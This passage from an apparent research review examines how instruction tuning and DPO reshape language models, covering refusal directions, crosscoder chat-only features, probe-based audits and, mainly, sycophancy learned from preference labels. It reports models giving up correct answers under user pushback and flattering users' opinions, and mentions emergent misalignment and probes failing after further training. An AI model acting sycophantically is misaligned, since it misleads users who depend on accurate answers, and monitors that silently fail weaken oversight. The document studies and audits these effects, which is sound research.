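The base model's direction had almost no effect, so an auditor who looked for refusal along it would miss the mechanism. The third row suggests that tuning may not create the direction from nothing. Another team made Tülu 3 from the same base model with different data, yet its direction works well in Meta's model. Du and colleagues also found that directions from chat models could change refusals in base models. If adding a direction makes a base model refuse, the base model's later layers must already respond to that direction. Tuning may then have taught the earlier layers to produce it when a request is harmful.

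Their experiments with facts are better evidence that tuning adds something new. They ran a model on a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced part of the statement's representation with the corresponding part from a true statement. Representations from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but those from the tuned model often failed in the base model. The tuned model could still use the base model's format, and tuning had apparently added another.

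Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, searched for features new to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the base and chat models' representations from one shared set of activations, much like the universal autoencoder for three vision models. Each unit has one output direction per model. A unit whose base-model direction has length zero seems to belong to the chat model alone.

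Most of the 3,176 units that looked chat-only under the usual training loss were artefacts. The loss penalises the length of the output directions, so it can shrink a weak direction to zero even though the base model has the feature. It can also leave other units to represent the same feature in the base model. A version that drops this penalty and keeps only the most active units largely avoided both problems. Its chat-only units included several for different reasons to refuse, one for false statements by the user and one for questions about the model's own feelings.

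To test whether these units matter, Minder and colleagues added the units' contributions to the base model's representation and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over roughly the first nine tokens of an answer, adding the more chat-specific half of the units closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. About 40% of the chat-only units fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Copying the chat model's representation at those markers alone worked at least as well as adding the best half of the units. Much of what tuning adds may therefore concern the format of a conversation. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different places, so the units for refusal could be either.

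### Agreement learned from preference labels

Training on preference labels can make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of them answered correctly. They then objected to the answers in one of 11 ways, for example by telling the model that it was wrong and should admit it. OLMo 3 7B gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

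Only 11 examples in the preference data, or 0.004%, contain a factual correction by the user, and none of them rewards giving in. But in nearly half the pairs, the preferred answer came from the large model Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. The large model writes better answers, but it is also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the sycophancy rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels on the same texts, it was 0.6%.

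The labels determined the result. Instruction tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, as we would expect if the information is in the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. Across 15 student models trained on answers from different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates.

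That does not mean preference training is where sycophancy begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three other tests on every stage of three open models. Their results for OLMo 3 7B, next to the earlier ones, are:

| Test | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct multiple-choice answers (Blank and colleagues) | – | 12% | 32% | about the same |
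| Gives up correct maths and medical answers | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

A neutral score on the opinion test would be 50%, so even the base model leans towards the user's opinion. A base model has learned to continue documents, and a document that opens with someone's firm views often continues with similar ones. Across all three models and tests, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

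The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that the official preference training of Tülu 3 slightly reduced the tendency to give up correct answers. When Blank and colleagues regenerated Tülu's preference data with the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled, so the effect depends on the source of the preferred and rejected answers. Yang and colleagues also argue that instruction tuning matters more than preference training because its examples activate a sycophancy direction about as strongly and are 7 to 43 times as numerous. This argument is weak for DPO, which learns from the difference between the two answers in each pair. Yang and colleagues found that the preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones in all three models. Much of the instruction data also came from models that had gone through preference training.

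Fel and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of DPO without the sycophancy. They first confirmed that filtering the data would help little. A language model judged fewer than 1% of the answers sycophantic, and more of those were rejected than preferred. Removing the 30,000 pairs that most activated their sycophancy direction lowered the model's rate of sycophancy only slightly.

They then applied the reliance penalty from their bird experiments to DPO's margin, the amount by which the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. They computed the sycophancy direction as a difference of means from the model before DPO. With the training data unchanged, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, while the average score on six general benchmarks rose about as much as with ordinary DPO. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering and penalising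 individual answers did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces both sycophancy and the benefits of training.

The penalised model still encoded sycophancy. The original direction's AUC for detecting it fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a refitted linear probe separated the cases perfectly throughout training. So the labels, not what the model could represent, determined how much this feature affected its answers.

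It is less certain what the direction represents. When another language model described the tokens that activated it most, the descriptions were mostly about formatting and the ends of sentences, and mentioned agreement only in the first eight layers. Only one of the team's ways of measuring reliance worked well here, while nearly all had worked on birds. The test also counts only answers that were initially right, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score.

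### How far the vision results carry over

The closest case in vision is an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned on Waterbirds. The model still encoded the bird, but its answers followed the background. Retraining only the last layer on a few hundred balanced images corrected this. GPT-4o's recovery after fewer than 150 examples looks similar, but fine-tuning GPT-4o also changed how active its internal features were, so the recovery may not have come from a change in the readout.

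Class collapse probably carries over less well to language models. In the small linear model, an encoder that starts from tiny weights never needs to encode a property that the labels ignore. Tuning starts from a network that already encodes many features, is comparatively short, and still requires the model to write fluent, factual text. We expect most features to survive tuning, and the probes for truth and harm suggest that they do. None of these studies trained a language model from scratch on labels alone, so they don't show what the labels would produce without pre-training.

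They also lack an obvious control, a base model that receives the same amount of further training on raw text. Further training alone can make a probe fail. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a model partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps. Correcting for a rotation of the representation recovered only about half of the lost performance.

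### Auditing a tuned model

An auditor with a probe from the base model should therefore test it on labelled examples in the tuned model and compare it with a newly fitted probe, despite the good transfer that Tsatsos found. If the new probe does much better, the feature is still there and the old probe is out of date. The comparison should include false alarms at the threshold in use, since these can rise while the AUC stays the same, as with the chest X-ray classifiers.

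A clean audit of the base model doesn't guarantee that the tuned model will be safe. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) supports this with behavioural evidence alone, from six versions of a model that differed only in the last part of pre-training. After instruction tuning, the six were closely matched in refusals, general ability and instruction following. Their refusal rates then diverged when they were all trained with the same DPO recipe.

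Steering can give some warning, since it shows whether the later layers respond to a feature that is not yet active on ordinary requests. Repeating the measurement during tuning can also help. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into correct ones, the toxic persona unit became more active when only 5% of the answers were wrong, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% wrong answers for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers knew which unit to watch because they had already studied models that misbehaved.

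For preference data, the auditor should also test the models that wrote the answers. Asking the two Qwen models the same 1,000 questions would have revealed the problem, which reading the OLMo 3 pairs one by one would have missed.
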